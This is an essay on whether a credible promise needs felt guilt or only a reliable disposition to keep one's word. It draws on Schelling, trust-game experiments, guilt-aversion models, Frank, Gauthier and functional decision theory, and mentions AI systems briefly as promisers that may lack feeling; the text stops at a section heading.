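# Whether credible commitment requires felt cost or only a reliable disposition

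## What makes a promise credible?

A promise is an assurance that the promiser will do something later. People use promises to get others to act first. A taxi driver takes a passenger across town before being paid, and a construction worker works all month before receiving a wage. Michael, in *The Philosophy and Psychology of Commitment*, uses these two cases to show how much of ordinary life depends on expecting other people to do what they have said. The difficulty is that the passenger has already arrived when the fare is due, and he would be richer if he left without paying, at least if nobody could catch him.

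A commitment is credible when the other side has good reason to expect the promiser to carry it out even though breaking it would benefit the promiser. Being believed is not enough, since a swindler's victims believe him without good reason. There are two main views of what that reason could be. The first is that the promiser would find breaking the promise painful. The second is that the promiser reliably will not reconsider, whatever it feels or does not feel. The difference matters for any promiser whose capacity to suffer is missing or in doubt, such as an AI system.

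### Schelling and the power to bind oneself

Much of the modern discussion goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, whose *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) described a class of tactics whose essence is "some voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". His example is a house worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. If the buyer just says he will go no higher, the seller won't believe him, because the seller knows that he would. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and must forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. His claim is now true, and he can prove it by showing the seller the bet.

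In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school, from reviews of a game theory book he had not read. *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self* (Fontaine, 2024) traces the 1956 essay mainly to negotiations over foreign aid, though readers often connect the idea with nuclear deterrence.

Schelling treats the promise as a commitment to the other party in a bargain, and he thinks the parties need one whenever their agreement leaves either of them an incentive to cheat. The power to make such a commitment is valuable to the promiser. Corporations, for example, benefit from their legal right to be sued, because nobody would lend to a company that couldn't be taken to court. In another of Schelling's examples, a kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to release his prisoner. The prisoner would gladly promise not to inform on him, but once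 free he would have every reason to talk, and the kidnapper could hardly ask a court to enforce the deal. Schelling suggests that the prisoner confess to something that would expose him to blackmail or, if he has nothing to confess, commit such an act in front of his captor.

### Reoptimizing

The prisoner's promise is not credible because his captor expects him to reconsider it later. An agent reoptimizes when it ignores its promise and chooses whatever looks best when the time comes to perform. An agent that always does this cannot bind itself with words alone, even if it is sincere when it speaks. The promisee can predict that the promise will not affect the agent's later choice by using backward induction, which means reasoning from the last choice back to the first, and will then turn the offer down.

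A person who refuses to reoptimize can still change their mind. Michael discusses the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that an intention is useful because it settles a question and lets a person move on to the next one. If someone chooses the cinema over the theatre but reconsiders when he has to pick a metro line, he has gained nothing by choosing. But if the line to the cinema turns out to be under construction, it may be sensible to think again. Michael points out that Bratman gives no rule for when to persist.

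At least part of the line between acceptable and unacceptable reasons for reconsidering a promise is easy to draw. Both parties could foresee the gain from breaking the promise, and the promisee asked for the promise to guard against it, so the gain is not new information when it arrives. A promiser who reconsiders because the money is now within reach is doing what the promisee feared, while one who reconsiders because the road has flooded may still be a good partner.

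### Support from outside

Courts can make a promise credible by attaching a penalty to breaking it. Reputation can do the same if other people can see what the promiser did. Repeated dealing works because a party who breaks a promise risks losing future bargains. Schelling imagines two parties who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second has a reason to cheat. If they split the sum into many small contributions and take turns, neither ever risks more than one contribution, and a party who cheats early forfeits the rest of the arrangement.

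All these devices work on an agent that reconsiders what is best for it when the time comes to perform, because they make performing the best choice. They allow a corporation to borrow money whether or not it can feel remorse. Someone who thinks that commitment rests on feeling can accept all of this. The disagreement is about promises that lack such outside support, as when a voter sells his vote in a secret ballot and the buyer has no way to check.

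Fessler and Quintelier, in *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, draw a useful distinction between objective and subjective commitment. A commitment is objective when the agent's own act has attached external costs to backing out, and subjective when the agent values the chosen course above the others for its own sake. Deciding to save for retirement doesn't create an objective commitment, but putting the money in an account with a heavy penalty for early withdrawal does. Reputational costs count as external, even though people care intensely about their reputations. A person who is indifferent between two options and takes the one that others will praise has no subjective commitment to it.

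In his essay, Schelling imagines a cult whose members treat the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If everyone knows who belongs, a member who says the words has made a final offer, whereas an outsider who names a price is only bargaining. Schelling works out how negotiations would then go, but he says little about what happens inside a member who has said the words and now wishes he hadn't. The thought of breaking them may fill him with dread, or he may just not reopen the question. Either would give his partners the assurance they need, and the two views disagree about whether the dread is dispensable.

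### A trust game

In a trust game, one player decides whether to rely on another, who can then honour or exploit that reliance. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) had students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, play a version with the following payoffs in dollars. Player B can send player A a written message before A decides, so B is the promiser and A the promisee. B keeps the promise by choosing to roll a six-sided die, and A receives money unless it comes up 1.

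| What happens | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|
| A stays out | 5 | 5 |
| A trusts, B breaks the promise | 0 | 14 |
| A trusts, B keeps the promise | 12 with probability 5/6, otherwise 0 | 10 |

If B keeps his promise, A gets 5/6 × 12 = 10 on average. The die hides B's choice, because A may get nothing even when he keeps his word, and nobody tells her what he chose. Charness and Dufwenberg had in mind an employer who can see whether a project succeeds but not how hard the employee works.

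Breaking the promise gains B 14 − 10 = 4 and costs A 10 on average. Suppose A is risk-neutral, so she cares only about her average payoff, and let *p* be the probability that B keeps his promise. Trusting him is worth 10*p* to her and staying out is worth 5, so she should trust him when *p* is greater than one half. (In another version of the experiment, each player got 7 if A stayed out, which raises the threshold to seven tenths.) If B cares only about his own money and decides again when it is time to act, he will break the promise, so *p* is zero. A foresees this and stays out, and each gets 5 instead of an average of 10.

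A message changes none of these payoffs. One B acknowledged the problem, writing "I have no way of assuring you that I will roll", and then rolled. Another gave his partner his word and did not roll. Of the 24 B's who promised in this version of the game, 18 kept the promise, and 22 of the 24 A's who received a promise chose to trust. At that rate of keeping, trusting a promiser was worth $7.50 on average, compared with $5 for staying out. A promise was therefore a fair reason for trust in this group, though the sample is small and Charness and Dufwenberg counted any statement of intent as a promise.

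External incentives can hardly explain why most of these promises were kept. The players met only once, the message could not identify its sender, and no court would enforce the promise. Players might still have cared what the experimenter thought, but *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports statistically indistinguishable results when the experiment was repeated under a double-blind procedure designed to remove that concern. The players who kept their promises probably did so for internal reasons.

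### Felt cost, functional cost, reliable disposition

Three descriptions of what might be inside B are easy to confuse. A *felt cost* is an unpleasant conscious experience, such as guilt, that breaking a promise brings or would bring. A *functional cost* is an internal penalty that makes an agent less likely to break its promise, whether or not the agent feels anything. A *reliable disposition* is a stable tendency to keep promises across the situations that matter, including tempting ones.

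Let *c* be the size of the internal penalty in dollars. B keeps his promise if 14 − *c* is less than 10, that is, if *c* is greater than 4. This inequality doesn't depend on what the penalty feels like to B, or on whether he feels anything. The same is true of much of the economics of promising. Vanberg (2008) gave his subjects the same choice between rolling and not rolling, with euros in place of dollars. *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, his paper on the experiment, contrasts guilt at letting others down with a preference for keeping one's word. A formula for such a preference shows how much money a person would give up to avoid breaking a promise, but not whether the person would feel bad about breaking it.

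A felt cost will often be a functional cost too, since people generally avoid what hurts. But either can occur without the other. Suppose B would pay $3 to be spared the guilt of cheating. If he cheats, he gets $14 and feels guilty, which leaves him with the equivalent of $11, still more than the $10 he would get by keeping his promise. A would be wrong to rely on B's guilt, even though it is genuine. One can also at least describe an agent that has no experiences but whose decisions include a penalty for breaking promises. The question is whether such an agent would lack anything that credibility requires.

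Unlike a felt or functional cost, a reliable disposition is a fact about what an agent does over a range of cases. Either kind of cost might produce it, as might something that is hardly a cost at all. Fessler and Quintelier describe an agent whose ranking of the options stays the same over time, so that today's ranking fully predicts tomorrow's. They hold that the internal costs of breaking a commitment come mainly as painful emotions, but in their account the stability of the ranking is what guarantees performance.

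The range of cases matters as much as the stability. A record of promises B kept when keeping them benefited B gives A no evidence of what B will do when B can gain 4 by cheating. Similarly, a penalty of 5 is more than enough to deter cheating in this game, but it would not be if the payoffs rose tenfold and the gain from cheating became 40.

On the phenomenal reading, commitment depends on conscious feeling, so an agent that would never find breaking its word unpleasant lacks something commitment needs. On the functionalist reading, commitment depends only on what the agent's internal states do. If they reliably stop it from reoptimizing, A has all the reason she could want to trust its promise, and guilt is just one of the states that could play this role.

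### Three roles for a felt cost

The claim that commitment needs a felt cost could mean several things, which call for different kinds of argument. The felt cost might be a *cause*, meaning that B keeps his promise because breaking it would make him feel bad. This psychological claim underlies the idea of guilt as a commitment device, and experiments can help test it. If people keep their promises just as often when they would feel little guilt about breaking them, that is evidence against the claim.

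A felt cost might also be *evidence*. A cannot see *p* directly, so she has to estimate it from what she can observe of B. Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, connect this role with the causal one. In their view, a merely stated promise is not very credible because the speaker can break it later. An emotion that binds the speaker would make the promise more credible, but only if he can also display the emotion, for example with a smile.

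Binding and displaying do not always occur together, however. If B dreads his own guilt but hides it perfectly, he will keep his word if he gets the chance, but A cannot know that, so she may well stay out and leave them both with 5. Visible discomfort at the thought of cheating might also go along with honesty because the same upbringing produced both. A could then use the discomfort as a sign of honesty even if it never stopped anyone from cheating.

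A third possibility is that a felt cost is *part of what it is to promise*. In the standard philosophical account that Michael describes, a promiser takes on an obligation by giving an assurance that the promisee acknowledges, and both know that this has happened. The account does not include feeling, and Michael complains that it does not explain why an obligation should move anyone to act. Someone who gives felt cost this role would add the condition that only a being that could suffer for breaking a promise can make one. Whether to add it is a question for theories of promissory obligation, and no rate of cooperation in a trust game could settle it. If the condition holds, an unfeeling B that rolled the die 99 times in 100 would not have promised A anything, even though trusting it would be worth $9.90 to her, nearly twice what she gets by staying out.

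## How would guilt make a promise credible?

In the 1980s the economists Robert Frank and Jack Hirshleifer proposed that an emotion can bind a person much as an enforceable bet binds Schelling's house buyer. Frank (1988), in *Passions within Reason*, begins with "commitment problems", in which people can do well only by binding themselves to behaviour that will later go against their interests. Schelling's kidnapper and prisoner face such a problem and solve it with blackmail. Frank thinks that guilt, anger and love often solve such problems too.

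Someone who feels uneasy when he cheats may stay honest even when he knows that nobody would catch him, and people who know this about him will want him as a partner. He gives up whatever he could have gained by cheating, but Frank argues that people often lose more by being unable to make a believable promise. In the trust game, for example, B gives up 4 by rolling but loses 5 if A doesn't trust him. A still needs some way to recognise an honest B, and much of Frank's book is about the visible signs of emotion.

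Frank also thinks that most of his readers already accept the theory. He asks them to imagine losing an envelope containing $1,000 in cash and marked with their name, and to think of someone outside the family who would certainly return it. Most people can name somebody. Their confidence can't rest on that person's record, because if he had kept an earlier envelope, its owner would never have found out. Frank thinks they are confident because they believe they know his motives, and are sure he would feel terrible if he kept the money. This is an everyday example of the phenomenal reading. It is evidence of what people believe about their friends, though, and Frank grants that many seemingly trustworthy people have let their friends down.

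### Penalty or loss of control

An emotion could bind B by imposing a felt cost that he weighs against the $4 he would gain by cheating. It could also bind him by leaving him no choice, which wouldn't require a felt cost.

Reed and DeScioli give an example of the second, a house seller who can't control her outrage at a low offer. She has in effect committed herself to wrecking the sale if the buyer won't pay, and this gives him a reason to give in whether or not staying calm would have been painful for her. Similarly, a B who gives his word might then be unable to bring himself to choose anything but the die. A can count on an average of 10 from him without considering *c* at all. In *How the Mind Works*, Pinker (1997) looks for a Darwinian reason why people have emotions they cannot control.

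Frank sometimes seems to be describing a loss of control. In one of his examples, Smith wants to steal a $200 briefcase from Jones. Jones could get it back by taking Smith to court, but he would lose $300 in earnings, and he is about to move to a distant city, so he has no reason to build a reputation for toughness. Smith can steal the briefcase safely if he knows that Jones is rational, but he leaves it alone if he knows that Jones would be furious and go to court anyway. Frank describes the furious Jones as driven by emotion instead of reason. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books took the lesson to be that calculating, selfish creatures would do worse than impulsive, emotional people.

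But Frank uses "rational" and "self-interested" as synonyms. He notes that on another common definition, where rationality means choosing effective means to one's ends, even a blood feud can be rational. On Frank's usage, Jones is irrational whenever he acts against his material interest, however calmly and carefully he decides to do so. Going to court leaves him $100 worse off, but he will still go if seeing Smith punished is worth more than that to him.

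Elsewhere Frank writes that feelings commit people to act, but not strictly or irrevocably. A hungry person can refuse to eat, but he stays hungry. A wronged person can let the matter drop, but he has to live with his resentment. Frank compares such a feeling to a tax on behaving otherwise. He also says that, for purposes of analysis, a person who wants to avoid guilt can be described as having a "taste" for honesty. In an earlier paper, *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), he asks whether a self-interested person would choose preferences that include a conscience, which also puts conscience among the things a person weighs.

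Frank's theory is therefore mainly a penalty theory. A B bound by guilt can reconsider when the time comes to perform. Unlike an agent that reoptimizes, he still gives his promise some weight when he reconsiders, and he rolls if *c* is above 4.

Raising the stakes can help distinguish a penalty from a loss of control. A fixed penalty stops deterring once the temptation is large enough, whereas someone who has lost control isn't comparing amounts. Frank reports intuitions that fit each account. Most people think they know more people who would return $100 than would return $1,000, and a person who returns $1,000 without hesitating might still keep $50,000. Yet most also say they know somebody who would return any amount, even to a stranger or to someone they disliked. If such a person exists, a fixed penalty doesn't explain their behavior.

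Reed and DeScioli think that emotions generally respond to costs and benefits. A starving hunter, for example, feels less fear of a dangerous animal than a well-fed hunter does, because he has more to gain from the kill. If guilt worked this way, it would shrink as the gain from cheating grew, so it would protect A least when the temptation to cheat her was strongest. An emotion makes a good commitment only if it doesn't weaken much as the gain it has to outweigh grows.

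### Hirshleifer's condition

Frank credits a 1984 version of Hirshleifer's essay *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987) with taking the idea in its title further than earlier writers had. In *The Affections and the Passions* (1993), Hirshleifer divides emotions into two types. Affections are stable patterns of goodwill or ill will towards particular people, while passions are responses to what someone has just done, friendly or unfriendly. He argues that either type can lead a self-interested partner to cooperate, within limits.

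An affection enters B's calculation. Suppose B is fond of A and values each dollar she receives at some fraction of a dollar of his own. Rolling costs him 4 and brings her 10 on average, so he rolls if the fraction is above 0.4. A passion such as gratitude for A's trust might also raise the value B puts on her payoff, or it might make him return the favour without thinking. Hirshleifer's definition of a passion covers both. Guilt over a promise doesn't fit neatly as an affection or a passion, because it is a response to what B himself has done.

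Hirshleifer uses *King Lear* as an example of benevolence failing to bring about cooperation. Lear gives his kingdom to his two elder daughters, who then turn against him. In the trust game he would be A, the player who moves first. A's fondness for B does not reduce what B can gain by cheating, so the emotion has to belong to B, who makes the promise.

Hirshleifer also says that emotions can survive evolutionary competition with rational, self-interested players only if the emotional party gains materially, not just by feeling good. In the trust game, a B with a conscience gains 5 each time A trusts him, compared with being left out, and a B without one gains 9. The conscientious B therefore comes out ahead only if A trusts him more than 9/5 = 1.8 times as often as she trusts the other. If A can't tell them apart, guilt only reduces B's material gain.

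This condition doesn't mention how guilt feels. If natural selection gave people a conscience for this reason, it did so because of the effects on their behaviour and their partners' trust, and an unfelt penalty with the same effects would have met the condition equally well. But selection works on what is available. Collins (2012), in an essay on Robert Frank's *Passions Within Reason*, suggests one way guilt might have evolved: people who already gave too much weight to immediate gains acquired emotions that restrained them in some situations, rather than the foresight to work out when cheating would hurt them later. Such a history would explain why humans have guilt without showing that every reliable promiser needs it.

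### Guilt that depends on expectations

So far the penalty *c* has been a fixed number. But people do not seem to feel equally guilty towards everyone they disappoint, and economists have tried to model this by letting *c* depend on what the other person expected. Charness and Dufwenberg built such a model for their trust game, and *Guilt in Games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2007) extended it to games in general.

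Let *q* be B's second-order belief, in this case the probability that he thinks A assigns to his rolling the die. Since rolling gives her 10 on average, he thinks she expects 10*q*. If he cheats she gets nothing, so he believes he is letting her down by 10*q*. His guilt is that amount multiplied by *s*, his sensitivity to guilt. He keeps his promise if

14 − 10*sq* < 10, that is, if *sq* > 0.4.

If B thinks A sees a 0.8 chance that he will roll, and so expects $8, he will roll if his sensitivity to guilt is above 0.5. If he thinks she sees only a 0.4 chance, and so expects $4, his sensitivity must be above 1, which means he would have to mind her losing a dollar she had counted on more than he minds losing a dollar himself.

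Battigalli and Dufwenberg's general formula differs slightly because it counts only the disappointment that B's choice causes. A would have got nothing anyway if the die had come up 1, which happens one time in six, so B is responsible for only five sixths of the disappointment. This raises every threshold by a fifth.

| Chance of rolling that B thinks A assigns | Payoff B thinks A expects | Sensitivity needed | Sensitivity needed, allowing for the die |
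|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | $10 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | $8 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | $5 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 0.4 | $4 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

The model explains how words alone could affect B's choice. A promise can change what A expects, and B knows this. Suppose B has a sensitivity of 0.6 under the simpler formula. If he has said nothing and thinks A gives him a 0.4 chance of rolling, his guilt from cheating is equivalent to losing $2.40, which is too little to stop him. If he then promises to roll and thinks this has raised her estimate to 0.8, the guilt is equivalent to losing $4.80. That is enough to make him roll, so A was right to believe him.

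Because B's guilt depends on how far he lets A down, credibility is also partly circular. Whether his promise is worth believing can depend on whether A believes it. If she doesn't, and B knows it, he can't let her down by much, so he would feel little guilt about cheating. At *q* = 0 he would feel none, however prone to guilt he was, and so guilt would not make him keep the promise.

A's choice to trust limits this problem. If she is risk-neutral, she trusts B only if she thinks the chance that he will roll is at least one half. If B knows this, he can conclude from her trust that *q* is at least one half. Any guilt sensitivity above 0.8 will then make him roll, whatever he believed before she chose.

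The penalty in this model also grows with the stakes. If all the payoffs rose tenfold, B would gain 40 by cheating, but A would expect 100*q*, and the condition would still be *sq* > 0.4. So if B keeps his word in the small game, he also keeps it in the large one. This may be closer to what people imagine when they think of a friend who would return any sum. It also removes one weakness of the fixed penalty, but only by assuming that *s* stays the same as the amounts grow, which may not be true.

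A stranger implication is that a promise to a pessimist binds less than a promise to an optimist. Other models avoid this. Miettinen, in *Promises and Conventions*, assumes that people feel guilty for breaching an agreement, and guiltier the more harm they do. If that guilt is proportional to the harm, B's guilt depends on the 10 that A loses on average, and he rolls if his sensitivity is above 0.4, whatever he thinks she expected. Experimenters have tested which assumption better describes people who keep their promises.

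Battigalli and Dufwenberg distinguish the guilt described so far, which they call simple guilt, from guilt from blame, where a player minds what others will conclude about him. Suppose Cleo has $2 that either Ann or Bob can steal, and both are equally sensitive to guilt. The thief gains $2 and Cleo loses $2, so simple guilt deters the theft when the sensitivity is above 1. But Cleo sees only that her money is gone and cannot be sure who took it. She must give at least one of them no more than a 50% chance of being the thief. That person expects at most half as much blame as if she were certain, so guilt from blame is a deterrent only if that person's sensitivity is at least 2.

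The die similarly protects B from blame. A promiser who minds only being blamed is therefore least reliable when nobody can check on him, which is exactly when the promisee has no outside support. Simple guilt doesn't have this weakness, because B knows what he did.

### A penalty that nobody pays

If B rolls, he ends up with $10 and no guilt, however sensitive to guilt he is. The guilt term reduces his payoff only if he cheats, and if the term is large enough, he never cheats. Battigalli and Dufwenberg write that guilt may affect behaviour so as "to render the associated pangs counterfactual".

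A large penalty therefore hurts a reliable promiser no more than a small one. If B could choose his own *c* and let A see it, any number above 4 would get him the same $10. A very large *c* would hurt him only if he sometimes had to break a promise for a good reason, such as a flooded road, and felt guilty anyway.

Someone who keeps his promise never feels the guilt of breaking it, so the guilt itself cannot be what stops him from cheating. His disposition to feel guilty if he cheated is what binds him. Similarly, a saver whose account has an early withdrawal penalty may have savings only because of that penalty, even though he never pays it.

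Frank's comparison with hunger is a little misleading. Hunger comes before the meal and drives a person to eat, and resentment comes before the revenge, but guilt over a broken promise comes after the promise has been broken, when it is too late to help A. Guilt can influence B's choice only if he somehow anticipates it, and his expectation can be wrong. If he wrongly believes that he would be tormented, he will roll, and A is safe with him at least until he cheats once and discovers that he feels fine. A is not safe with a B who would be tormented but doesn't expect it, because he will cheat and regret it afterward.

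Defenders of the phenomenal reading can accept all this. They need to claim only that a reliable promiser would suffer if he broke a promise, and that this is why he is reliable. This is a weaker claim than the slogan that promises bind because breaking them hurts. Two people who have never broken a promise may both have felt no guilt about broken promises, even if one would be devastated by breaking one and the other would not care.

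### What the guilt term represents

The other consequence is that the term *s* × 10*q*, like the rest of a utility function, represents choices, whatever the person feels. Frank makes the same point when he says that guilt and a taste for honesty are interchangeable for purposes of analysis. The formula fits someone who dreads guilt, and it would also fit a firm whose staff must record a 60-cent cost in the accounts for every dollar by which they disappoint a customer.

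Battigalli and Dufwenberg say that their function for simple guilt does not represent a utility "experienced" by the player, because it depends on what the other player actually believed and did, which the guilty player may never learn. They assume only that he tries to maximize its expected value, given what he believes. They do begin by calling guilt unpleasant, and Charness and Dufwenberg write that a guilt-averse player suffers. This psychology is their reason for adding the guilt term, but the results would be the same if nobody felt anything.

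Choices alone do not always reveal a person's motive. B might roll because he dislikes the inequality of ending up with 14 while A has nothing, and this need not involve guilt. In *Guilt and Fairness*, Stringhi (2026) set out to separate the two motives with an experiment. According to a summary from the Prague University of Economics and Business, the two theories make opposite predictions about its results. If distinguishing guilt from a concern for fairness takes a specially designed experiment, an ordinary record of kept promises can hardly distinguish felt guilt from unfelt guilt.

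The best reply for the phenomenal reading is that a term in a formula doesn't cause anyone's choices. If B's choices fit the formula, something in him must be doing what the term describes. In human beings, the obvious candidate is the anticipation of guilt. People know what guilt feels like, expect it to be unpleasant, and act to avoid it. The psychologists whom Battigalli and Dufwenberg quote say that people who feel guilty about failing a partner's expectations change their behaviour to avoid feeling guilty again.

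Some evidence supports the reply. Bracht and Regner (2013), in *Moral Emotions and Partnership*, used psychological scales to measure how prone people were to guilt, then had them play a partnership game in which they could exploit each other. Proneness to guilt helped explain their behaviour beyond what their promises and second-order beliefs explained. This suggests that *s* is connected with something people can report about their feelings, although a reported tendency to feel guilty could accompany honesty without causing it.

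I find the reply convincing as an account of most people, but it leaves open what the anticipation consists of. It might itself be unpleasant, a pang that B feels when he thinks of taking the $14. Even a perfectly reliable promiser would then sometimes bear a felt cost, and it would come before the choice, in time to influence it. Or the anticipation might be an unemotional prediction, as when someone knows that having a tooth out will hurt but feels no pain now. B's decision would then rest on a belief about how he would feel, perhaps learned from breaking promises as a child, and he could decide to roll without feeling anything unpleasant.

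## Can an agent be bound to its word without a felt cost?

In a case philosophers call Parfit's hitchhiker, after Derek Parfit, a driver finds a traveller dying in the desert. She offers to take him to the city if he will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive and give it to her. She will have no way to make him pay, but she is extremely good at telling when people are lying. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), dying would be as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy.

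The driver is in player A's position in the trust game and the traveller is in B's, since he gains $1,000 by breaking his promise once he is safe. Unlike A, the driver can tell something about the other person's intentions before she decides. Suppose he knows what he will do in the city, she judges correctly 99 times out of 100 whether or not he would pay, and his life is valued at $1,000,000. If he would pay, he loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100 and his life in the other, an average loss of $990 + $10,000 = $10,990. If he wouldn't pay, she leaves him behind 99 times out of 100, and his average loss is $990,000. With these stakes, it is better to be someone who pays even if her judgement is only slightly better than a coin toss.

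A traveller who would feel guilty about cheating can get the lift, provided he would give more than $1,000 to avoid the guilt and knows this about himself. But his reason for paying doesn't matter to the driver's test, so someone who would pay out of habit, or because he regards the matter as closed, passes just as easily.

The test also detects only lies, so a traveller who sincerely expects to pay will pass it even if he will change his mind at the cash machine. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by assuming that their agents are clever enough to know what they would do on arrival. A real driver would want to know whether the traveller will actually pay, and his sincerity doesn't guarantee that.

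### Keeping to a plan

The philosopher David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), contrasts straightforward maximizers with constrained ones. A straightforward maximizer does whatever is best for him at each choice. A constrained maximizer does his part in a mutually beneficial arrangement as long as he expects the others to do theirs, even when he could get more by cheating. Since people can partly see each other's dispositions, they will let constrained maximizers into arrangements from which they exclude straightforward ones. Gauthier argues that being a constrained maximizer is therefore in a person's own interest, and that it is rational to act as one when the time comes to do one's part.

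At the cash machine, a constrained maximizer sees that the driver has done her part and that he is $999,000 better off than he would have been without the deal, so he pays. He doesn't reoptimize, because he doesn't treat the last $1,000 as a reason to defect from a deal that has served him well. He would not, however, cooperate with someone he expected to cheat him.

Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice reaches a similar result through a different argument. It addresses how agents should make a series of decisions, and it competes with two other approaches.

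| Agent | How he chooses | What he expects in the desert | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Picks the plan that looks best now, without asking whether he will carry it out | That he will pay | Gets past a lie detector, then keeps the money |
| Sophisticated | Predicts his later choices and rejects any plan he would abandon | That he won't pay | Can't honestly promise, so the driver leaves him |
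| Resolute | Adopts the best plan and then carries it out | That he will pay | Gets the lift and pays |

The sophisticated traveller uses backward induction, and he can save himself only with an external guarantee, such as a watch worth more than $1,000 that he hands over as a deposit. If he has nothing to hand over, he dies, whereas the resolute traveller needs no deposit.

*McClennen on Resolute Choice* explains that McClennen wants a plan the agent can defend both when he makes it and when he has to act on it. The defence is that coordinating choices over time saves resources the agent values at both times. This is persuasive for someone who will need many lifts, because he will keep wanting to avoid the cost of deposits and contracts. It is less persuasive for a traveller who will never need another. Once in the city, he agrees that the plan was worth making, because it persuaded the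 driver to give him the lift that saved his life, but handing over the money now adds nothing to that.

Bratman also favours sticking to plans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), he adds that a planner should consider how things will look at the end. This helps someone saving for retirement, who would regret spending the money. It helps the driver less, because a selfish traveller who walks past the cash machine may look back on the whole trip with satisfaction.

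### Counting the driver's prediction

A resolute traveller sticks to his earlier decision to pay. A traveller who follows functional decision theory can reconsider the whole question at the cash machine and still conclude that he should pay.

Yudkowsky and Soares present functional decision theory as a rival to the two standard theories of rational choice. Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the best effects. Under evidential decision theory, he chooses the act he would be happiest to learn he had chosen. Under either theory, a hitchhiker who has already reached the city should not pay the driver the $1,000 he promised, because paying would have no good effects for him and learning that he was $1,000 poorer would be bad news.

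Under functional decision theory, an agent treats his decision as the output of a mathematical function and chooses the output that would lead to the best outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and whoever predicts him to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Both give 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. Similarly, when the driver studies the traveller in the desert, she is in effect working out what his way of deciding will lead him to do in the city. If he imagines deciding not to pay, he must also imagine that she probably predicted this and drove away. He therefore compares an average loss of $10,990 if he pays with one of $990,000 if he doesn't, and he pays.

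The functional decision theorist, like an ordinary reoptimizer, chooses afresh when the time comes. The reoptimizer takes the lift as given, because it is in the past, and asks only whether to pay the $1,000. The functional decision theorist asks which way of deciding does better over the whole scenario, including whether he gets the lift.

This makes his reliability depend on the promisee. Let *t* be the chance that A trusts B in the trust game if his way of deciding leads him to roll the die, and *u* the chance that she trusts him if it leads him to cheat. Rolling gives him 5 + 5*t* on average, and cheating gives him 5 + 9*u*. A functional decision theorist rolls if

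5 + 5*t* > 5 + 9*u*, that is, if *t* > 1.8*u*.

This is the same ratio that determined whether a conscience leaves its owner materially better off. If A trusts B 90% of the time when he would roll and 40% of the time when he would cheat, rolling is worth 9.5 to B and cheating 8.6, so he rolls. If A is a poorer judge and trusts B 60% of the time when he would cheat, cheating is worth 10.4, so he cheats.

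In Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment, a B who meant to cheat could have written the same message as an honest one. A functional decision theorist in B's place would have had little reason to roll, unless he thought A had worked out how people who reason like him decide. Outside the laboratory, a promisee often knows more about the person making the promise. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out that modelling how another agent decides is much like judging it by its reputation. Even so, in this theory the promise itself gives the agent no reason to keep it. The traveller pays because the driver predicted what he would do. If she had picked up hitchhikers at random, he would have no reason to pay her, even if he had given her his word.

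Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this, perhaps unintentionally, with a case that involves no promise. A person faces two transparent boxes, one holding $1,000 and the other $1,000,000. A reliable predictor put the $1,000,000 there only because she foresaw that he would leave the $1,000 behind when he saw both boxes full. They argue that leaving the $1,000 is exactly equivalent to paying the driver, and they recommend both. Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. One explanation Yudkowsky and Soares offer is that the driver's case has moral overtones, since cheating her betrays someone who saved your life. If that explains the difference, ordinary confidence in paying comes partly from considerations that their theory gives no weight.

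### Sen and the wish to escape guilt

The economist Amartya Sen used "commitment" for a motive that concerns more than the agent's own welfare. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, describe his essay *Rational Fools* (1977) as a critique of rational choice theory based on distinguishing narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. In Sen's example, your concern about torture is sympathy if knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick. It is commitment if the knowledge doesn't make you feel worse off but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it.

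Sen regards acting from sympathy as in an important sense egoistic, because the other person's pain has become one's own and one acts partly to relieve it. He first defines commitment as choosing an act one believes will leave one worse off than some available alternative. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, shows why Sen also needs a broader definition. A choice may happen to be best for a person's welfare without that being his reason for making it. He acted from commitment if he would have made the same choice even when he expected it not to be best for him.

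Suppose that B's guilt about cheating would be as bad as losing $6. Cheating would leave him with the equivalent of 14 − 6 = 8, and rolling gives him 10. If he rolls only to escape the guilt, he picks the option that he believes is better for him, so he doesn't meet Sen's first definition. He doesn't meet the second either, because if he had expected to feel no guilt, he would have compared 14 with 10 and cheated. His guilt isn't quite sympathy in Sen's sense, because it concerns what he has done and not just how A is faring, but his motive is just as self-regarding, since he rolls to spare himself a bad feeling.

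Another B might expect the same guilt but roll because he gave his word. He would still roll if he expected to feel nothing, so he is committed. On Peacock's reading, a committed choice can raise the agent's welfare, lower it or leave it unchanged, because it is defined by a reason independent of welfare. Sen thinks that such reasons are closely connected with morality, though they can also come from loyalty to a class or a community. This kind of promiser can notice that he would gain by cheating and still keep his word, because he isn't basing his decision on his own gain.

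Sen's definition concerns motives, so it doesn't settle whom A should trust. If B's guilt always outweighs the temptation, he is a safe partner, though he isn't committed in Sen's sense. A committed B might still give his promise too little weight to refuse a large sum. But if Sen is right, the slogan that promises bind because breaking them hurts describes a calculation of personal advantage that includes the pain.

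### The case for reconsidering

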